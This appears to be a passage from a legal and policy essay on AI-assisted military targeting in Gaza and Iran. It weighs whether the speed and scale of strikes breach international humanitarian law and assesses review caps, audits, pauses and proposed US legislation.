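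Once a commander learns that the estimates have been too low, he can't rely on them as before under the *Galić* test, even if the software still displays the old figure. The same reasoning applies to military advantage. If an army has killed 50 local commanders and the rocket fire has not decreased, an officer considering an attack on a fifty-first should expect less advantage from it than the officer who considered the first attack did.

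## Whether the number and pace of attacks can itself break the law

In a statement of 26 January 2025 on its strikes in Gaza, the Israeli military (IDF) wrote that during a war there is "no limit on the number of lawful strikes", or on their pace or the munitions used. It called criticism based only on such figures superficial and misleading. It also held that officers did not break the law by skipping some methods of estimating civilian harm when they lacked time.

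Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, rejects defences of this kind for failing to take precautions when the attacker's own choice of a method using AI left less time for verification. The briefing accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints, but says that feasibility is "not infinitely elastic".

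These positions conflict less than they seem to. The IDF was writing about lawful strikes, and it says every commander must assess each one. Human Rights Watch does not claim that the number of earlier strikes makes a later one unlawful. They disagree about whether an army that launches strikes faster than its staff can check them may treat the missing checks as unfeasible.

Bo and Dorsey argue in *The ‘Need’ for Speed* that both speed and scale create legal problems. Fast decisions can leave too little time for precautions, with or without software. A long list of targets also makes strikes more likely, because people tend to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. Bo and Dorsey doubt that an army working as Israel's reportedly did in Gaza could comply with the law at all. Their point about long lists is plausible, but an extra strike isn't unlawful merely because such a list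 prompted it. Their point about speed is stronger because it concerns a specific duty to take precautions.

In *No weapon, technology or method of war*, ICRC president Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council on 24 November that people must keep control over how wars are fought, whatever weapons or technology they use. This principle would not limit the speed of attacks. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gives more legal detail, says that people must determine whether each attack is lawful and that someone who attacks solely on the basis of a program's output is a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC describes greater speed as a source of risk, including miscalculation, but not as a violation.

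The ICRC wants to limit the number of attacks an autonomous weapon can carry out. It proposes this as part of a new treaty that would add to existing law, which suggests it doesn't think existing law already contains a numerical limit.

### Lack of time as an excuse

Precautions are feasible if they are practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations, so a shortage of time can excuse a missing precaution. To defeat this excuse, a critic must identify the precaution, show that the attacker could have taken it with more time, and show that the attacker had no sufficient military reason for moving so fast.

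For its claim about self-imposed pressure, Human Rights Watch cites Dorsey and Bo's article *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) but no court judgment. Dorsey and Bo use Israel as a case study and argue that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort oversight and accountability. Similarly, under general international law, a state that breaks an obligation cannot plead necessity if it helped to cause the emergency. This comparison supports the claim but does not prove it, because necessity excuses a breach, while feasibility determines what the attacker was required to do.

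The claim also goes too far if it covers every shortage of time that an attacker helped to create. If a commander orders an assault at dawn and an enemy gun opens fire on his troops from a window, he has seconds to respond, and a lawyer would still take that into account even though he chose to attack. It makes more sense to ask what the army gained by moving fast. Speed should count in judging what was feasible if it brought a real military advantage, but it should count for little if the army hurried only to get through a long list of targets.

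Armed forces often explain the value of speed with the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), in which the side that completes the cycle first gains the advantage. Bo and Dorsey report the criticism that this model was designed for settings such as air combat and fits urban warfare poorly. Officers planning to bomb a man asleep in his flat do not face a fighter pilot's risk of being shot down if they hesitate for a second.

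Armies buy targeting software to save time. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype that took part in a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. A critic would still have to show that verification, and not just the clerical steps, became shorter.

### An invasion, a fleeting target and a planned bombardment

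On the morning of 7 October 2023, thousands of militants crossed into Israel under cover of rocket fire. Suppose an Israeli officer watching a drone feed sees a dozen armed men at a gap in the fence and more coming out of a farm building behind them. Hamas's attack has left the officer little time, and people in the nearest village may be killed with every minute of waiting. The officer may attack after a very short check, even if the same check would be indefensible a month later.

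The IDF describes similar conditions. It says close-quarters fighting severely strained command and control, more infiltrators could have come through the fence, and there was a threat of a second front in the north. It therefore adjusted its regulations so that forces on the ground could respond, but left some powers with the ranks that usually hold them and reaffirmed every commander's duty to follow the law.

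The emergency justifies haste only for targets connected to it, not for a storeman at home whom nobody expects to fight that night. The IDF writes more broadly that the threat required it to strike thousands of military objectives and militants in a relatively short time. It adds that Israel's war aims, including completely dismantling Hamas's military and its rule in Gaza, also dictated the scope and speed of the attacks. Israel chose those aims, and although they may be legitimate, they do not explain why a particular man had to be attacked two days before officers could have finished checking his file.

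According to Abraham's sources, officers received general approval to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, when the fighting inside Israel was over. But rockets were still hitting Israel, so there was good reason to hurry an attack on a launcher or its crew.

Israel could argue that constant attacks kept Hamas from regrouping and that a slower campaign would have let its fighters move underground. This is a real military consideration, but its weight depends on how much proper checks would have slowed the campaign. For example, if checks had reduced strikes on junior fighters from 100 a day to 60 without delaying attacks on launchers and command posts, the army would have postponed 40 attacks a day on its least important targets. It would need evidence that avoiding this delay mattered enough to justify bombing homes that nobody had properly checked.

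A fleeting target can leave even less time to check it than an invasion does. Suppose a rocket crew drives its launcher out of a garage, fires and disappears within five minutes. The crew sets the deadline, and if the attacker waits, it loses its chance to hit the launcher and people may die in the next salvo. The attacker still has to do whatever checking is possible in those five minutes.

Officers might also treat a wanted man as a fleeting target when his phone enters a block of flats at nine in the evening, even though he usually sleeps there and leaves at six. That routine would give them nine hours, and a drone could arrive in 40 minutes to watch the entrance. If he left early, he would probably be back the next night, so waiting would delay the attack by a day. Officers could also have established weeks earlier whether he belonged to the military wing and which families lived in the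 block. A shortage of time that evening excuses them from only those checks that nobody could have done earlier.

The attacker may have contributed to this shortage by tracking more men than it can watch. If 12 men arrive home by nine, and the army has three drones that each need an hour to check a house properly, the drones can cover nine houses by midnight. The army is not obliged to bomb the other three that night, and waiting would delay attacks on three junior fighters by a day. If officers bomb those houses unwatched, it is because somebody entered more names in the tracking system than the drones could cover.

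The IDF makes a similar argument about warnings. It says the law does not require a warning when a militant might escape or when there is too little time, such as when an enemy attack is imminent. In that example, the enemy sets the deadline. The argument would be much weaker if officers had no time to warn a building's residents only because another strike was scheduled 15 minutes later.

Lack of time is least convincing as an excuse for an opening bombardment that planners have prepared for months, because the attacker chooses the date. Postponing the attack could still lose a military advantage, for example if enemy commanders will meet in one place only that morning. But most of the checking can happen before the date, and comparing a target list with new satellite pictures does not alert the enemy. The attacker can therefore hardly blame a lack of time for failing to check buildings,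 which stay where they are.

Suppose the planners reach the last evening with 100 of 1,000 sites unchecked. They can leave those 100 out of the first wave, at the risk that the enemy will empty some of them overnight. They should have foreseen that they might run out of time and started by checking the sites where surprise mattered most. Once the attack begins, the enemy will move its forces, and a lack of time may again be a good excuse for incomplete checks on targets that appear only then.

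The United States has not said how long its planners worked on the first day's targets in Iran. If they had months, a lack of time is a poor excuse for failing to notice the school in Minab. If political leaders gave the planners only a week, they should have to explain what military advantage they would have lost by allowing a second week.

### Constant care when commanders set the pace

The duty of constant care applies to all military operations, so it can cover decisions commanders make before anyone has planned a particular attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol interprets "operations" to include any activity of the armed forces with a view to combat. An order to double the output of a targeting office fits that description. The more detailed duties in article 57(2), however, apply to people who plan or decide on an attack, and a general who only sets the daily number of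 new targets could deny doing either.

Bo and Dorsey find it hard to see how an office complies with this duty if its goal is to generate as many targets as possible. The ICRC says that armed forces developing or using decision support should also consider tools designed specifically to protect civilians, such as software that tracks where civilians are and alerts troops to them. In *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), Bruun and Bo, two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, apply the duty to biased software and warn that speed and scale compound the risk. A program that has learned to wrongly suspect everyone from a certain district can affect every list the army uses, whereas an analyst who makes the same mistake spoils only his own files.

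To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that the people who set the pace gave too little thought to civilians and could reasonably have done more to protect them. The best evidence would be the staff papers. A plan to add 200 targets a day would count against the army if nobody had asked who would check them. The army would have a good defence if commanders had considered 300 a day but settled on 200 because the reviewers could not check more, even if some mistakes followed.

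This argument is difficult to make because the duty has no clear standard. Two armies could disagree about whether 200 targets a day was careful enough, and no rule would settle it. No international court has condemned the pace of a campaign on this ground.

### Fast attacks and indiscriminate attacks

Under article 51(4) of the Protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a method or means of combat that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A high pace of attacks does not prove any of these. An army can drop 400 bombs in a day and aim each one at a carefully checked objective. Even a single shell is indiscriminate if it is fired into a town without being aimed at a military objective.

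Bo and Dorsey believe that Israel ignored both the duty to aim at a specific objective and the ban on treating a wide area as a single objective. Their best evidence for the first claim is a source's statement that forces, to save time, had shelled an area based on a rough phone location. If the gunners knew only that a man was somewhere among 40 houses, they had no specific objective to aim at. Assessing the claim would require knowing how rough the location was and what the gunners fired at.

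For the second claim, Bo and Dorsey do not identify any bombardment that treated separate objectives as one. Lavender's list is poor evidence of such a bombardment, because each name on it was a separate target, usually with its own address.

Human Rights Watch relies on the part of the rule about effects that cannot be limited, arguing that an attacker who cannot anticipate what an AI system will do cannot limit the effects. To apply this argument to a program that suggests targets, a critic would first have to show that the program is part of a method or means of combat. The ICRC includes AI systems that influence how an army uses its weapons among the methods that states must review. Bo and Dorsey concede that decision support does not fit squarely into the legal category, though its consequences may be comparable.

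The critic would then have to prove that the effects could not be limited, which is harder. If an hour of checking would have removed most of the wrong names from a list, the army could have limited the effects. Its failure to do so breaches the duty to verify, and calling the method indiscriminate adds little. The argument that the method is indiscriminate is stronger if the program makes many errors and produces names so fast that no staff the army could assemble could correct them, though the army could still limit the effects by using fewer of the names.

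### The duty to organise an army that can comply

Article 80 of the Protocol requires states to take all necessary measures to carry out their obligations, to give orders that ensure compliance, and to supervise how their forces carry out those orders. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent and suppress breaches by their subordinates. Customary law, which also binds Israel and the United States, requires every state to ensure that its armed forces respect the law of armed conflict. Assaad and Dorsey say that states and commanders have an unambiguous duty to ensure compliance and cannot outsource it to technology.

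This is the most promising route for a complaint about pace, because it concerns the whole arrangement and not just the last officer to see a file. Suppose an office has 240 working hours a day and needs an hour to review each target properly, but its commander demands 400 reviews a day. Each reviewer may do their honest best in the 36 minutes available per target and reasonably believe that nothing more is feasible. Even without knowing which files are bad, the commander can know that the office can't properly review 400 targets a day.

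A critic would have to prove that the office lacked the capacity for adequate review, that the people in charge knew or should have known this, and that they could have supplied more reviewers or demanded fewer targets. A letter from the head of the office asking for either would be strong evidence that they knew. The army could answer that it had no more trained reviewers, but it would still have to explain why it did not reduce the number of targets.

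An army cannot meet this duty just by having lawyers approve the software before it enters service. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Assaad and Dorsey think that Gospel and Lavender could in principle pass such a review, because the main difficulty is how people use the systems and how many targets the systems generate. They add that Maven's shift from analysing video to targeting may require a new review.

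The ICRC similarly recommends updating a review whenever an army uses a system in a new way. It is unclear whether an increase in volume alone counts as a new use. But a program that made ten suggestions a day when lawyers approved it, and now makes 1,000, puts very different demands on the people who check them. A review of only the program's accuracy would not cover this change.

Holding a commander criminally responsible is much harder. The prosecutor must normally show that subordinates committed crimes, that the commander knew or should have known about them, and that he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A careless failure to verify a target is not by itself a war crime under the Rome Statute. A state can therefore be responsible for an overloaded targeting office even if nobody who worked there or ran it committed a crime.

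### What a large number of strikes can prove

Few authorities say that a large number of attacks is unlawful in itself. Spoljaric (2026), in *We can no longer pretend that what we are witnessing*, a speech to the Security Council in May, came closest when she said that the scale of destruction and suffering across war zones was not in accordance with the law. She was speaking about wars from the Middle East to eastern Europe, not proposing a maximum number of strikes. (Whether total civilian harm can make a campaign unlawful is a separate dispute.)

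Most critics describe scale as a danger to compliance with the law. In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, the ICRC's chief legal officer, Droege, told the Security Council that speed and scale "might lead to" rubber-stamping, and that the most technologically sophisticated wars had brought "acceleration, amplification and escalation of destruction". The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* page says the use of AI could accelerate the pace and scale of warfare and create serious risks for civilians. Human Rights Watch writes that speed and scale "can" make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. Even if these claims are right, someone would still have to prove that people failed to assess actual attacks.

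A large number of strikes can help prove this when considered together with the number of reviewers and the kinds of target. In the office with 240 working hours and 400 targets a day, if 300 of the targets are launchers and trenches in open country that need five minutes each, reviewing them takes 25 hours. That leaves 215 hours for the other 100, or more than two hours each, so the total of 400 is no cause for suspicion.

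If 300 of the targets are instead inhabited houses that need at least an hour each, the reviewers could have properly examined no more than 240 of them, even if they ignored everything else. At least 60 houses therefore received too little scrutiny. This supports a finding that the state failed to organise its reviews, and it gives investigators a good reason to demand the files. It could not support a conviction for bombing one particular house, because we cannot tell from the calculation which houses these were.

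International courts can draw inferences of this kind. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state without access to the evidence may rely more freely on circumstantial proof, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Armies similarly control the records of their targeting offices. But for Gaza and Iran, outsiders don't know how many people reviewed targets or how many of the targets were houses, so the calculation is a reason to investigate, not proof.

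The IDF objects to judging each mission in a war with tens of thousands of targeting missions as if it were a single attack under "laboratory conditions". This is a fair defence of an officer who made an honest mistake in one target file, but a weaker answer to the charge that the army took on more missions than it could review, because the army decided how many to take on.

The IDF and its critics agree that being listed on Lavender is not enough to confirm that a man is a militant, but they disagree about what happened in practice. Three officers told the New York Times that some units treated men as confirmed militants just because they were listed. The IDF replied that it was unaware of this, that it would breach its protocols, and that the officers might not have known about later checks by commanders. Three accounts are too few to establish how common the practice was. They would be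 easier to believe if those units also approved far more names per analyst than others did.

The files on individual attacks would be better evidence than the total number of attacks. They could show whether the army had relied on numbers instead of judgment, a danger that Dorsey links to speed and scale in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note for HCSS, a research institute in The Hague. Suppose investigators open 100 files on junior fighters bombed at home in one week. If each file contains a score, an estimated death toll and a signature, but nothing about the man's role or whether the attack could have waited, the army will find it hard to argue that somebody assessed each attack.

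## Rules and procedures for keeping review in step with volume

The 20 reviewers in the earlier examples work 12-hour shifts, for a total of 240 hours a day, so they cannot spend an hour on each of 400 targets. Their commander can send them fewer targets, find more reviewers, or shorten the reviews that matter least to civilians. Records, audits and pauses can reveal that reviewers had too little time, but do not give them more.

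### A cap on nominations

A cap would stop an office from accepting more target nominations than its reviewers can examine. It works better if it is set in hours of review instead of number of targets, because some targets take much longer to review than others. In a day, the 20 reviewers could examine 580 targets if 100 were inhabited houses at two hours each and 480 were launchers in open country at five minutes each. If every target were an inhabited house, they could examine only 120.

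Human Rights Watch comes close to proposing a cap. It wants states to keep the speed and scale of military AI "within the cognitive capacities of users", but a cap would require turning that phrase into a number. Just Security suggests that Congress consider how to build safeguards into faster campaigns, but notes that the US military tends to resist restrictions on pace or scale.

If 400 nominations arrive each day, each needs an hour, and reviewers have time for only 240, the other 160 must wait or drop out. The army loses little if those are storemen and guards but could lose a lot if one is a rocket crew, so officers need a way to move urgent targets to the front of the queue.

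The cap becomes a formality if the commander who wants more targets also decides how long a proper review takes. He can declare that 36 minutes is enough for a house, and the same staff can then approve 400 houses a day within the rules. Somebody outside his command should set the time, preferably after testing how long reviewers need to find mistakes planted in the files.

### More reviewers, and the cuts to US civilian-harm staff

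The commander could instead add 14 people, who would supply the missing 160 hours. Once they are trained, this doesn't slow targeting at all. But it can take years to train someone to read intercepts in a foreign language or advise on proportionality, so the army has to hire them before the war. Commanders may also respond by demanding more targets. If the enlarged office receives 800 targets a day, each gets about 31 minutes, less than the 36 minutes a target would have had before anyone was hired.

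The new people should not all be analysts. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning involves many planners with different expertise, who check one another. A lawyer, a weapons expert and somebody who knows the town would do more to replace those checks than ten more analysts reading the same database.

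The United States has reduced its specialist staff for preventing and responding to civilian harm. Just Security reports that resources for this work have fallen drastically since early 2025, although the policies remain formally in force. At the Iran campaign's average of 330 targets a day, Central Command's original team of ten, working 12-hour shifts, could have spent 22 minutes on each target. The one person left after the cuts could have spent about two minutes, though the military refilled a handful of posts for the campaign. The team had other duties, so the real times would have been shorter. Reportedly, no such specialist assessed the school site in Minab.

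The cuts also affect later targets because they reduced the number of staff who investigate strikes. With fewer investigators, an army takes longer to learn that its records are out of date or that its casualty estimates are too low.

A bill by Senator Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon to keep an office for civilian harm in its policy branch. This would make the office harder to abolish, but an office with one employee could meet the requirement. Similarly, the Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that military AI works in realistic conditions, even though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

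### Whether the US bills require time for review

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in 2026. Just Security compared them and found that they do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. So none guarantees that the person checking a target has enough time or is independent of the commander who wants to strike it. The table shows how close each bill comes to guaranteeing this.

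| Bill | Senators | Provision that bears most on review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Operators must assess whether outputs comply with US and international law |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, but allows a waiver |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Uncertain or anomalous outputs must go to additional human review |
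| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Commanders or operators must understand the operational context of a weapon system |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Sorts AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | The Pentagon must study when AI improves or degrades people's performance |

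Schiff's bill gives operators the most relevant task, but an operator with 400 outputs to assess could do it badly and still comply. The bill by Kelly and Tom Cotton only orders a study, but it could eventually improve review more than the others. If the study measured how many mistakes people catch at 20 cases a day and at 200, Congress or the Pentagon would have a basis for limiting caseloads.

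Parts of these bills went into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Section 1647 would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or stop a system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the context in which it operates. This requirement suits a weapon that fires by itself, but it adds little when software only suggests a house as a target, because an analyst can always decline the suggestion and the difficulty is knowing whether to. The section would also require training in how to question and override outputs. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee that wrote this text also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

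The act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate committee reported its version on 15 June (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked it in July over the Iran war, and the House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke could still compare the House bill only with the committee's text (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 4 December, Faisal cited a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders might release a compromise within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). That text will show which AI provisions survived.

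Section 1524 of the House bill, championed by Representative Sara Jacobs, is the proposal that matters most for programs like Maven. It would order the Pentagon to extend Defense Department Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The directive, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Clark called the extension a "big change". The House subcommittee's wording, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations.

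The Pentagon would have to write rules on human responsibility, traceability, testing, training and human intervention, but it would decide their content. A revised directive could set a maximum caseload for reviewers, or it could just repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition, and apply it to more software.

### More review for riskier targets

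An army can save time on easy targets and spend it on difficult ones. Suppose 320 of the 400 daily targets are military vehicles or trenches far from any civilian and take ten minutes each, while the other 80 are in inhabited areas and take two hours each. The total is about 213 hours, so the 20 reviewers can review all 400. Only the 80 difficult targets take longer than the 36 minutes each target would get if review time were divided equally.

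The Coons-Reed bill and section 1647 both provide for different levels of human judgment, and section 1647 would create two tiers based on risk. But both apply these levels to AI systems rather than to individual targets, so Maven could fall into the same tier whether it flagged a tank in the desert or a building in a town. A commander would still need a separate rule to allow more time for reviewing the building.

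Gillibrand's bill would send individual outputs to another person when they are uncertain. This would help with a man whose score barely reached the threshold, but not when a wrong output has a high confidence score. For example, software that relied on the military's outdated records might not have marked the Minab site as uncertain.

For the same reason, officers should sort targets by the age of the evidence and by what stands nearby, not by their label in the file. "Naval base" sounds like an easy case, but this method would have put the Minab building among the difficult ones, because its data were old and homes, schools or clinics often stand near a base inside a town. If officers may choose the tier themselves, and a low tier means approval in ten minutes, they will be tempted to rate every target low-risk. An auditor can check for this by comparing the tiers with a map.

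### A fresh check before release

A target that passes a careful review on Monday may be full of refugees by Thursday. The targeting system could withhold coordinates from a crew until somebody has examined evidence from, say, the previous 24 hours. The Israeli procedure and the Danish and Norwegian manuals already call for rechecking, but withholding the coordinates would enforce it.

If each check takes 15 minutes, checking 500 targets a day takes 125 hours of work, or 11 people on 12-hour shifts. Strikes are delayed further when planners have no recent picture and must wait for a drone or satellite. A strike on a warehouse may then happen a day later, but when a launcher is about to fire, there may only be time for the attacking crew to check it by their own view.

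A lock would be harder to ignore than the alerts about old intelligence that people reportedly dismissed before the Minab strike, especially if only a named senior officer could override it and had to write down why. The number of overrides would then show whether the lock works. If officers override it for nine strikes in ten, it is little more effective than an alert.

### Records and random audits

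The Senate committee's text calls for records of the data and logic behind target selection, and Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records relating to targeting decisions. Just Security finds little guidance in the bills on what those records must contain.

To establish whether an analyst read the intercepts, an investigator needs to know who opened the file, which evidence they looked at, for how long, and what they changed or rejected. A record of why Gospel suggested a house doesn't include this. Software can log most of it automatically, which takes reviewers almost no time. Schiff's bill would help by distinguishing human actions from the machine's. It would also designate an accountable commander for each engagement or "class of engagements". If a general can be that commander for every strike on junior fighters at home, his name in the record doesn't show that anyone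 looked at a particular house.

Reviewers who know that their time is being measured can leave a file open while they do something else. An audit is harder to get around. Each day the army could draw 30 approved files at random and have people from outside the targeting office repeat the whole review. If one approval in ten had skipped a necessary check, the day's sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such file. If only one in fifty had, the chance would be 45 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would take about 150 files, or five days of audits.

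At two hours a file, auditing 30 files takes 60 hours, which five auditors can cover in one 12-hour shift each. Auditing after the strike delays nothing, but auditing before it may save somebody's life and holds up only the targets drawn for audit that day.

Gillibrand's bill would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI, and Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common good practices on auditing and post-operation reviews. Auditors should sample files at random, because the targeting office would otherwise have a reason to offer its best ones. Both chambers' defence bills would also create a repository for reports of AI failures, but it would contain only failures that somebody noticed and chose to report, and may never include a man killed because another person once owned his phone. Just Security says that few of the bills require reporting on civilian harm or overreliance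 on software.

Auditors can fail just as second reviewers can if they read only the army's records. Anyone who checked the Minab file against the military database would have concluded that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility. Searching a public map would have immediately given them reason to question that.

### A pause after grave civilian harm

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the relevant AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation. He compares it to the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions once its service has failed more than an agreed amount. He considers the House plan for Directive 3000.09 a start, but it would not automatically suspend anything.

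This measure would slow attacks the most. If a suspension after Minab had pushed the US military from 330 targets a day back to about 100, its reported limit before Maven, it would have struck about 3,200 fewer targets in two weeks. The reduction might have been smaller, since planners could have worked by hand through fixed targets they had already studied. Commanders could also narrow the pause. If the first inquiry points to outdated records, they can suspend only attacks on fixed sites that nobody has checked recently and keep attacking launchers that a drone is watching.

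By Airwars' count, more than four strikes a day in Gaza in October 2023 killed at least 15 people each. If 15 deaths triggered a pause in using the software, a new pause would have begun before the previous one ended, and commanders would either have stopped using it altogether or ignored the rule. A trigger based on deaths far above the estimate would identify the cases where the review had gone wrong. It would miss strikes in which officers expected and accepted a high death toll, but suspending the software would not settle whether those strikes were proportionate.

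Someone must also decide when the pause ends. Nearly eight months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still had not published its findings, and the 39-day campaign was long over. A government that waited for a full public report would go without the software for the rest of the war, so most would probably resume using it after a preliminary finding and delay the public explanation. The military would also have to record which systems contributed to each strike, or commanders could always deny that the relevant system was involved.

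### The United Nations and the Red Cross

Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, states, experts and campaigners met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI. At the meeting, Human Rights Watch asked states for an immediate moratorium on using AI "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they could guarantee human control, traceability and informed deliberation, among other things. It criticised the abstract references to "responsibility" in earlier international declarations on military AI, because states already have specific legal duties.

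A moratorium would be simpler to describe than a caseload limit, but its effect would depend largely on how the word "basis" was interpreted. The IDF says its analysts may not rely on a program's suggestion alone, so it could support the moratorium without changing its practice. Human Rights Watch also asks each state to explain in its military doctrine how it will maintain the standard of civilian protection when it uses AI. This modest request would let outsiders compare doctrine with practice, particularly if the doctrine gave review times or staff numbers.

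The ICRC's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General is more practical for a targeting office than the ICRC president's call in November for human control. As Hudson notes, the submission recommends reviews after operations, and re-testing or suspending an AI system when concerns emerge about its reliability, safety or legal compliance. An army following this advice would not have to wait for a massacre to suspend a program, and could do so if an audit found wrong names on a list.

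Rivals would find it hard to agree on minimum review times, because neither could see how long the other's analysts spend on a file. They could more easily agree to investigate civilian deaths and publish the results, since outsiders can at least see whether a report appears.

### An enemy who reviews less

Military planners can object that an enemy who accepts less review will strike first. Suppose two armies' drones find each other's artillery at the same moment. One army reviews the target for ten minutes and the other for one, so the careful army's guns are destroyed before they fire. If this keeps happening, the careful army may lose the war, and the civilians it was defending will live under the control of the less careful army.

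Bill Bender, a retired US Air Force general, makes a milder version of this argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He thinks AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but worries that controls could constrain it unnecessarily and that officials will be slow to loosen them as the software improves. The second worry is reasonable, because a two-hour review that made sense for a program with a 10 percent error rate may be wasteful for one that is wrong one time in a thousand. Any fixed review time should therefore have a set date for retesting.

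The artillery duel is a poor guide to most of the disputed reviews, however. Guns in a field are easy to recognise and have few civilians around them, and the law already accepts a very short check when waiting would get soldiers killed. In the example with 400 targets, reviewers spend three-quarters of their time on the 80 in inhabited areas. They are not racing against a sleeping junior fighter or a building that has stood beside a base for decades. Hamas had no targeting system that could outpace Israel's, and Iran could not have made it dangerous to look at a new image of Minab in the weeks before the war.

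Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, violations by one side also do not release the other from its obligations to civilians. An army may shorten a review because of the danger a fast enemy creates, but not because the enemy skips its own reviews.

The objection is strongest in a large war between equals, such as the invasion of Taiwan that Deptula has in mind. Suppose there are 10,000 targets a day, of which 2,000 are in ports and towns and need an hour of review each. That would take 167 people working 12-hour shifts. The United States could train that many in peacetime, but they would need secure places to work and connections that the enemy had not cut. When the connections fail, the people at the guns have to do the review themselves.
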